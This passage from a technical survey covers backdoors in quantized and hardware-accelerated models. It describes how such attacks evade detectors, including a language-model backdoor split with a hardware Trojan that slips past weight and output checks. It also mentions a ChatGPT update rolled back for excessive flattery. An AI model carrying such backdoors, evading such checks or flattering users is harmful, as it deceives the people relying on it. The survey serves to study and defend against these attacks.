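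The attack was strongest at 4 bits, where each rounding decision changes a weight more. Its success rate ranged from 78% to 100% across three architectures and three image collections. At 8 bits, it still exceeded 98% on ViT, a transformer model for images, but was less practical on the two convolutional architectures. On ResNet-18, it succeeded on only 35% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures. On the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, it succeeded 95% of the time, but clean accuracy was only 20.5%, compared with 53.4% after ordinary quantization. An owner who measured accuracy after conversion would notice such a drop.

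Neural Cleanse flagged seven of the nine quantized models, further evidence that rounding alone does not defeat trigger search. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to avoid Neural Cleanse, it flagged none.

An owner who has the original model can quantize it again with a tool from another source and compare the two files. Differences would not prove an attack, because some legitimate tools also round weights to the more distant value to preserve accuracy. But the owner could use the version from the tool they trust more.

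### Changing the rounding to remove the backdoor

If a backdoor depends on particular rounding errors, changing those errors may disable it. Ma and colleagues recommend adding a little random noise to the full-precision weights before quantizing them. In their experiments, a small amount of noise removed the backdoor, a somewhat larger amount brought it back, and a large amount weakened it again but also reduced accuracy. Without the trigger, an owner can't tell whether they have added the right amount.

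EFRAP, a defence from 2024, instead changes how the weights are rounded. It rounds some of them to the farther of the two neighbouring values while trying to preserve each layer's outputs. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) compared EFRAP with random noise and with a new method, QVec. The table shows the results for MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 under two attacks, one adapted from work on language models and one from *Qu-ANTI-zation*. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

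| Defence | Language-model attack, 8-bit | *Qu-ANTI-zation*, 8-bit | Language-model attack, 4-bit | *Qu-ANTI-zation*, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6%, 97.3% | 86.4%, 96.7% | 92.9%, 97.3% | 67.9%, 97.9% |
| Random noise | 92.8%, 5.8% | 66.2%, 34.6% | 69.8%, 32.8% | 71.1%, 93.3% |
| EFRAP | 92.3%, 0.5% | 88.3%, 1.3% | 88.8%, 5.4% | 85.1%, 1.5% |
| QVec (setting 0.98) | 91.1%, 0.2% | 90.3%, 5.2% | 90.9%, 18.2% | 82.2%, 14.3% |

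EFRAP reduced attack success to 5.4% or less in all four cases and did better than the paper's own method in three. Random noise left one attack almost intact. EFRAP lowered clean accuracy by at most about four percentage points, and it raised clean accuracy against the *Qu-ANTI-zation* attack.

EFRAP needs the full-precision model and control over its conversion, so it suits a developer but not someone who receives a finished app. It also targets only backdoors that depend on quantization. An ordinary backdoor works at full precision, so a method that preserves the model's outputs will probably preserve the backdoor too.

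### Which file to test

Pandey and Ye advise running defences before quantization, which makes sense for tests that need gradients. But defences run only at that stage would miss every backdoor that quantization activates or a later step introduces.

| Where the attacker intervenes | Full-precision file | File on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Training, ordinary backdoor | Active | Active |
| Training, backdoor activated by quantization | Dormant | Active |
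| Quantization tool | No backdoor | Active |
| Finished app, as in DeepPayload | No backdoor | Active |

The owner should therefore test the exact file the device runs, with a threshold set for that file. If the full-precision original is available, a trigger search on it is a useful extra check. After testing, the owner can record a fingerprint of the quantized file, as with MMGuard.

Ma and colleagues explain that users may prefer to test only the original model because it can have several quantized versions for different devices, and each needs its own test. Testing every version is easy with a fast scan such as DFBScanner, but trigger search is slow even for one version, and the total time grows with each version tested.

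A model made for integer arithmetic can also run very slowly on an ordinary computer. On Ma and colleagues' laptop, TFLite needed about 6 seconds per picture. At that speed, setting STRIP's threshold with 2,000 clean samples and ten blends each would take about 33 hours. Ma and colleagues stored the rounded values as floating-point numbers instead, which cut a training pass over 50,000 pictures from 83 hours to about 2 minutes. Another option is to run the test on the device itself, whose processor is built for integer arithmetic.

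### Backdoors split between the model and the chip

A test on a laptop can't show whether the device's chip computes what the model file specifies. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. The trigger makes up to three values inside the model unusual, but the model still gives the right label. A small hidden circuit on the chip, called a hardware Trojan, reacts to those values and changes the label.

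This attack requires a dishonest supplier who handles both the model and the chip, so it concerns companies that order custom accelerators or have someone program an FPGA for their model. Amgain and colleagues exclude ordinary processors and GPUs, so someone who puts a model on a standard microcontroller faces a different and probably smaller risk. They also acknowledge that there have been no widespread reports of such attacks on AI accelerators.

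Without the compromised chip, at most 0.6% of triggered pictures received the target label, compared with 93% to 100% in simulations with the chip. Neural Cleanse and MNTD flagged none of the altered models. TED and IBD-PSC, two run-time tests that examine the inside of the model, did no better than chance, although both easily detected a comparable backdoor contained entirely in the weights. The file misbehaves only with the compromised chip, so these results are not errors about the file itself.

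STRIP can run on the finished device, where the trigger does change the label, but its AUROC with the compromised chip was only 0.45 to 0.52. STRIP did almost as badly against the backdoor in the weights alone (0.48 to 0.63), so the result doesn't show that the chip caused the failure. Blending may change the small square so much that it no longer activates either backdoor.

A test before use can also miss the backdoor, because the hidden circuit can contain a counter that keeps the backdoor inactive until the device has run for a certain time or processed a certain number of inputs.

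*How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, extends the attack to language models. In the main experiments, on three models and three kinds of unwanted behaviour, the attack succeeded on 82% to 99.9% of triggered prompts with the compromised chip and at most 9.4% without it. WeightWatch, which looks for traces of changes to a model's weights, detected this attack no better than chance, though it detected a backdoor in the weights alone almost perfectly.

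The language-model attack can also start without a trigger in the prompt. The model writes the trigger itself during an ordinary answer, and the chip reacts to it, so a test that checks only the user's prompt would find nothing. This version of the attack, with a backdoor that makes the model refuse to answer, worked 99.7% and 99.9% of the time on the two models tested.

Tests that examine the model's answer had mixed results. ConfGuard, which looks for long runs of high-confidence tokens, caught 1% to 33% of triggered prompts with the compromised chip and was similarly weak against the backdoor in the weights alone. BEAT, a test for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, caught 93% and 97% on two models when the harmful answer began immediately. When the first 32 tokens were an ordinary refusal, it caught at most 12%, even when it examined 128 tokens.

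### Checking the chip

Engineers have three main ways to look for a hardware Trojan:

- Inspecting the design means searching the chip's circuit description for suspicious structures, sometimes with a trained classifier. The customer needs the design files, which a supplier may not share.
- Logic testing feeds the chip many inputs to activate rarely used circuits. In the language-model study, 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs never set off the backdoor. This is weak evidence that it would survive a targeted search, because random inputs are very unlikely to contain the trigger.
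- Side-channel analysis measures power use or timing and looks for signs of extra circuitry. It needs special equipment and usually a trusted chip for comparison.

In *HAMLOCK*, the extra circuits took up at most 0.1% of the chip's area and raised its power use by up to 3.4%, though for most designs the increase was 0.05% or less. In the language-model study, estimated power rose from 10.294 to 10.301 watts. Amgain and colleagues argue that normal differences between chips would hide such changes. But the figures come from design software, and neither study tested side-channel analysis on a physical chip.

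Both studies call for methods that check the model and the hardware together. A simple version would save some of the device's inputs and labels, then run the same model file on those inputs on a trusted computer. On a triggered picture, the *HAMLOCK* chip gives the target label while the computer gives the correct one. For a backdoor activated by quantization, the owner could compare the device with the full-precision model instead. Each check takes one forward pass on the second machine, but quantization also changes a few labels on clean inputs, so a single disagreement would prove little. There seem to be no published tests of this approach against either attack, and it can't reveal an ordinary backdoor, because both machines would give the same wrong label.

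## How can users who did not train the model take part in detection?

Users of a finished model see the inputs that an attacker sends, while a laboratory has to guess what the trigger might be. Many users also run the same model, so a discovery by one can protect the others. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2020) gives the example of an app on millions of phones. Users could also discover some backdoors by accident. If the trigger for a face-recognition model is a pair of glasses, a user may put some on and notice that the model's answer changes.

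### Letting a nearby server do the heavy work

A small device can run the entropy test, but it can't retrain a model. CoDefend, a system for industrial devices, therefore splits the work between the device and an edge server, which is a more powerful computer nearby. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A collaborative deep learning microservice for backdoor defenses in Industrial IoT networks*, describe three steps:

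1. The device runs the entropy test with 100 blends per input and sets aside the inputs it flags.
2. The device sends the flagged inputs and its clean samples to the server, which trains a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators. One generator learns to turn clean pictures into pictures like the flagged ones, and the other learns the reverse. A picture that passes through both should come back almost unchanged, which encourages the first generator to add the trigger and leave the rest alone.
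3. The server uses the first generator to add the trigger to the clean samples, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the model on both versions. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger.

Liu and colleagues tested CoDefend on four image collections, with 500 clean and 500 triggered test inputs. They call the share of clean inputs that the test flags the "false negative rate" and the share of triggered inputs that it misses the "false positive rate", which reverses the usual names. The table uses the usual names.

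| Pictures | Trigger | False alarms | Misses | Attack success after retraining | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | A | 0.1% | 0% | 1.97% | 98.70%, 98.62% |
| GTSRB | B | 0.6% | 0% | 2.06% | 95.80%, 95.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 0.38% | 0% | 2.53% | 88.27%, 87.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | D | 0.46% | 0% | 1.66% | 88.19%, 87.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | C | 1.2% | 0.8% | 2.19% | 70.46%, 69.35% |
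| CIFAR-100 | D | 1.6% | 1.2% | 3.47% | 68.37%, 68.05% |

Before retraining, the attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs in all six cases. The paper summarises the change as a fall from 98–100% to 0–3%, which is close to these figures. Retraining also cut attack success from 100% to below 5% on a CIFAR-10 model with two triggers for the same target class.

The comparison with other defences is less reliable because, for CIFAR-10, it pairs CoDefend's attack success after retraining (2.53%) with its clean accuracy before retraining (88.27%). Clean accuracy after retraining was 87.18%, slightly lower than three of the five rivals achieved, though CoDefend still had the lowest attack success.

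Liu and colleagues timed the test on a PC with a 3.2 GHz Core i5 processor and 8 GB of memory, not on a small device. The PC checked 1,000 inputs within 90 seconds, or about 0.9 milliseconds per blend, excluding the server's work. The same number of blends would take nearly five hours on the Cortex-M4 with the small benchmark classifier.

In real use, far fewer than half the inputs would carry a trigger, and this affects CoDefend more than it affects the entropy test alone. Suppose one in 10,000 pictures taken by a traffic-sign device contains a trigger. To collect 500 triggered pictures, the device would have to test 5 million, which takes 58 days at one picture a second. At a false alarm rate of 0.6%, it would also flag 30,000 clean pictures. Only 1.6% of the flagged pictures would then contain the trigger, compared with more than 99% of the flagged traffic signs in the experiment, so the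 CycleGAN would mostly learn to turn clean pictures into other clean pictures.

The rule for involving the server is also too sensitive. As Liu and colleagues describe it, a single flagged input is enough to treat the model as backdoored. With a false alarm rate of 0.6%, a clean model would have a 99.8% chance of raising at least one alarm in 1,000 inputs. If the device tests the model only before use, as the paper's workflow suggests, the test inputs will normally contain no triggers. CoDefend would work better if devices kept testing during use and the server waited for many similar alarms.

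### Searching with queries alone

A user who has received no triggered inputs can try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse needs gradients for this, but *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) uses only the model's outputs for queries and about 32 clean images. The user chooses a type of trigger, such as a patch, a faint overlay or a warp, and searches for one that makes the model assign the images to a given class.

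The share of pictures that change class is a poor guide for this search, because a slightly better trigger often changes no labels. DeBackdoor therefore measures how close each picture is to changing. For a target class t and an altered picture, let δ be the probability of t minus the highest probability of any other class. The score of a candidate trigger is the average over all pictures of

1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

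where λ sets how sharply the score rises when δ passes zero. Suppose a patch raises "speed limit" from 0.10 to 0.30 on a stop sign, while "stop" falls from 0.80 to 0.60. The label is still "stop", but δ has risen from −0.70 to −0.30, so the search knows it is on the right track.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and changes one feature at a time, such as a pixel's colour or the patch's position. It keeps every improvement, and it also accepts some changes for the worse so that it doesn't get stuck. It accepts these less often as the search goes on.

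Popovic and colleagues found that λ = 0.6 worked best, but that setting keeps the score between 0.35 and 0.65 if the score is computed from true probabilities. They report scores of up to 0.999, so they presumably used the model's raw class scores instead. A user who sees the probabilities can take their logarithms to recover the differences between raw scores, unless the app rounds the probabilities heavily. A user who sees only labels can't run this search.

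DeBackdoor separated clean and backdoored models almost perfectly in most tests. On models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, its AUROC was 1.00 for every combination of trigger type and dataset except patches on MNIST, where it was 0.90. Some of those patches covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, enough to turn one digit into another, so the search also found patches that worked as triggers in clean models. When it identified the wrong target class, the result was always "8", which is easy to make from other digits.

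Even when a test has a perfect AUROC, the user must choose a threshold. Popovic and colleagues use 95% for warping attacks, where backdoored models scored at least 97.8% on average. For LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise tailored to each picture, backdoored CIFAR-10 models averaged only 75.0% or 67.8%, depending on the version. Clean models averaged 15.8%, so the two groups were easy to tell apart, but a user testing a single backdoored model against a 95% threshold would most likely pass it. The search can also miss a trigger that doesn't resemble any type on the user's list.

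With 10,000 steps and 32 pictures, the search takes at least 320,000 forward passes per class. On a V100 GPU, this took 66 seconds per class for a CIFAR-10 model. On the Cortex-M4, it would take about 15 hours per class for the benchmark classifier, or more than six days for all ten classes. An accelerator such as the STM32N6 could do the forward passes for one class in about 75 seconds. For many users, the obstacle is sending the queries, because opening 320,000 pictures by hand in a phone app is impractical, and an online service may charge for the queries or block them.

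### Pooling alarms from many devices

Suppose 1,000 devices run the same traffic-sign model, which has 43 classes, and each tests 100 inputs. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the 100,000 tests produce about 1,000 false alarms. Now suppose an attacker puts trigger stickers on a few stop signs, and the devices test and flag 20 pictures of these signs. The table shows what someone who collects all the alarms would find if false alarms are independent and spread evenly over the classes.

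| What the collector counts | Without the attack | With the attack | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 1,000 | 1,020 | ±31 |
| Alarms with the label "speed limit" | 23 | 43 | ±5 |
| Alarms with the same yellow square | About 0 | 20 | About 0 |

The total number of alarms is not evidence of an attack, because 20 extra alarms are well within normal variation. The number of alarms per label is much more informative, because without an attack, the chance that any of the 43 classes would reach 43 alarms is below 1%. The yellow square is even stronger evidence, because unrelated false alarms are unlikely to contain the same pattern.

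In practice, false alarms will not spread evenly across classes. The model may be unusually confident about some classes, just as the digit "8" attracted false results in DeBackdoor. The collector therefore needs to know the normal rate of false alarms for each class, preferably from inputs known to be clean. Vaccine monitoring in the United States works in a similar way (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). Patients and doctors report side effects of a particular vaccine, and the authorities investigate any that appear more often than expected.

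A repeated pattern can also be innocent, such as a camera maker's watermark or an advertisement that many cameras pass. The collector can check by cutting the pattern out of a flagged picture and pasting it onto clean ones. If the model then labels 30 of 32 unrelated pictures "speed limit", the pattern works as a trigger, whoever put it there. The check needs only the model's output labels and 32 forward passes, which take about six seconds on the Cortex-M4. The pasted piece should be small, because a cut-out that includes a real speed-limit sign would make a clean model predict "speed limit" too.

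The best evidence that comparing patterns works comes from a related setting, decentralised learning, in which devices train a model together by exchanging updated versions with their neighbours, without a central server. In *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026), each device searched its neighbours' models for a trigger, using at most one picture per class. A device that found one checked what the suspect device's other neighbours had found, and rejected the model only if enough of them had recovered a similar pattern. Patterns from clean models looked random and differed from device to device, while those from backdoored models clustered around the real trigger.

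In a test with 16 devices, two of them dishonest, and very uneven CIFAR-10 data, the search alone rejected 82% of the models that devices received. Comparing patterns cut this to 14%, about the same as an ideal defence given the attackers' identities. Attack success fell from 78.0% with no defence to 6.9%. The search needs gradients, and Biswas and colleagues compared reconstructed triggers rather than flagged pictures, so the figures don't apply directly to alarms from phones. But the reason for the improvement still applies, because false alarms depend on each device's own data, while real ones share a cause.

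Dishonest devices can protect an attacker by reporting that they found nothing, or frame an honest device by confirming a false alarm. Biswas and colleagues therefore require more matching reports than the expected number of dishonest neighbours, and assume that each device has enough honest neighbours to supply them. Dishonest reports are harder for a public collector to handle because one person can create many accounts. The collector can reduce this problem by repeating the pasting check, which doesn't rely on the sender's honesty.

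Pooling results from many devices doesn't help if the test can't detect the attack. STRIP, for example, would still fail against warped pictures and source-class triggers if a thousand devices ran it. If the trigger differs from picture to picture, the collector can look only for a common target class, and if every class has its own target, even that reveals little. An attacker who uses the trigger only once, to open one door, sets off at most one alarm.

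### Voting on a new version of the model

Users can take a larger part in detection when they also help train the model. In federated learning, a server sends a shared model to selected devices, each device trains it on its own data, which stay on the device, and the server averages the changes. The server often can't see the individual changes, because they could reveal private data, so a dishonest participant can insert a backdoor unnoticed.

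BaFFLe, by Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), asks participants to judge each new version before the server accepts it. The method takes four steps:

1. The server sends the new model and the last 21 or so accepted versions to ten randomly chosen devices.
2. Each device runs them on its own labelled data. For every class, it measures how many pictures of that class the model gets wrong, and how many other pictures the model wrongly puts into it.
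3. The device compares the latest change in these errors with the changes between earlier versions. If the latest one is an outlier, it votes to reject.
4. The server discards the new version if the number of rejections reaches a quorum.

None of the voters has a triggered picture, so BaFFLe relies on side effects of the backdoor. In the main test, the attacker wanted the model to label cars in front of a striped background as "bird". With a quorum of five and 20 earlier changes for comparison, the voters caught every poisoned CIFAR-10 update and rejected only 2% to 3% of the good ones. The server alone, using its own data, rejected 11% to 19%. However, Andreina and colleagues repeated each test only five times, with a few poisoned updates per run, so the true miss rate could be well above zero. The number of earlier changes also matters. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters,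 BaFFLe made no errors with 20 but missed every attack with ten.

A dishonest voter can reject good versions to block training, or accept a poisoned one. The quorum for rejecting a version must therefore be larger than the number of dishonest voters, but small enough for the honest ones to reach alone. Andreina and colleagues calculate that ten voters can tolerate up to three dishonest ones even if half of the honest voters misjudge a poisoned model. This is optimistic, because three dishonest voters require a quorum of at least four, and if each of the seven honest voters has an even chance of being right, they would reach four only half the time. With two dishonest voters and a quorum of three, the eight honest voters would succeed about 86% of the time.

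An attacker can also train the poisoned model to make no unusual errors on the attacker's own clean pictures. This fooled the server in a third of attempts in two of three set-ups, but the server and the devices voting together caught every attempt. Andreina and colleagues attribute this to data on other people's devices that the attacker can't see. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result. BaFFLe missed an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to the previous one, and the backdoor worked on 80% of triggered inputs. Their explanation is that BaFFLe looks only at the final labels, which every attacker tries to keep normal. This is plausible, although they were testing a rival to their own method, on a model at an earlier stage of training.

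CrowdGuard has participants examine the inner layers of each other's models and vote on whether they are backdoored, then groups similar votes to filter out dishonest ones. It made no errors in almost all of Rieger and colleagues' tests, even with 49% dishonest participants. Because participants have to receive each other's models, CrowdGuard keeps the models in secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the device's owner can't read. Checking 20 models took 29.5 seconds on a server processor. Rieger and colleagues designed it mainly for organisations such as hospitals, and note that phone makers restrict access to the secure areas of their chips.

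BaFFLe has lower hardware requirements, but each selected device has to download about 200 MB of earlier models, or about 20 MB with compression. That is acceptable for a phone but impossible for a microcontroller with 2 MB of storage. Neither method helps someone who receives a finished model. However, users of an app could compare a new version's errors with the old version's, as BaFFLe does, provided the old version was clean.

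### Reporting an alarm

The collector in the example needs flagged pictures, but 1,000 of the 1,020 alarms come from harmless, private scenes in front of people's cameras. Each device could first send only the label and a fingerprint of the model file. If one label stood out, the collector could ask for the 43 pictures with that label, or small crops of them, and leave the other 977 on the devices. In a medical app, even the label may be too private to send.

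Many apps also hide the class probabilities, so their users can run only label-only tests. The developer could far more easily build a test and a report button into the app. Someone then has to receive the reports. Dai and colleagues distinguish reporting systems run by the company that operates the AI, an organisation that uses it, and an outside body such as a regulator or a charity. The developer can replace a bad model fastest, but may have planted the backdoor or may not want to admit to it. An outside body could also use the fingerprints to notice that alarms in several apps come from the same model.

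There seems to be no channel for devices to report backdoor alarms, and there seem to be no published field trials. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that pools individual reports about an AI system. The closest recent attempt is FLARE-AI, a website that turns one report into a form suitable for several developers, security bodies and incident databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, present it as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. It is meant for general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, and a person has to fill in at least six fields, which would not suit a sensor that raises several alarms a day. Huntr pays security researchers who report flaws in models, but a user with one suspicious photograph would have little to submit there. It has more than 16,000 members and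 a partnership with the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*.

### After an alarm

After a single alarm, asking for a PIN or another picture is usually enough. But the user should keep the flagged input, because if it does contain a trigger, it may be the only copy of that trigger that anyone besides the attacker has. The user can then run the pasting check to see whether the suspicious part changes the labels of other pictures.

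If a model has a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues recommend replacing it with one from a more trustworthy source. For an app from an unofficial store, that may simply mean installing the official version. If the official version has the same backdoor, the user can only stop using the app or wait for the developer to fix it. The developer can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did in April 2025, about a week after releasing a ChatGPT update that users found excessively flattering. Dai and colleagues use this case to show that scattered complaints can lead to action, but those users, unlike users of a backdoored model, could see the problem in ordinary conversations. Returning to an earlier version also removes a backdoor only if that version was clean. Retraining, as in CoDefend, doesn't need a clean earlier version, but it requires the weights, a good reconstruction of the trigger and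 a way to send the repaired model to every device.
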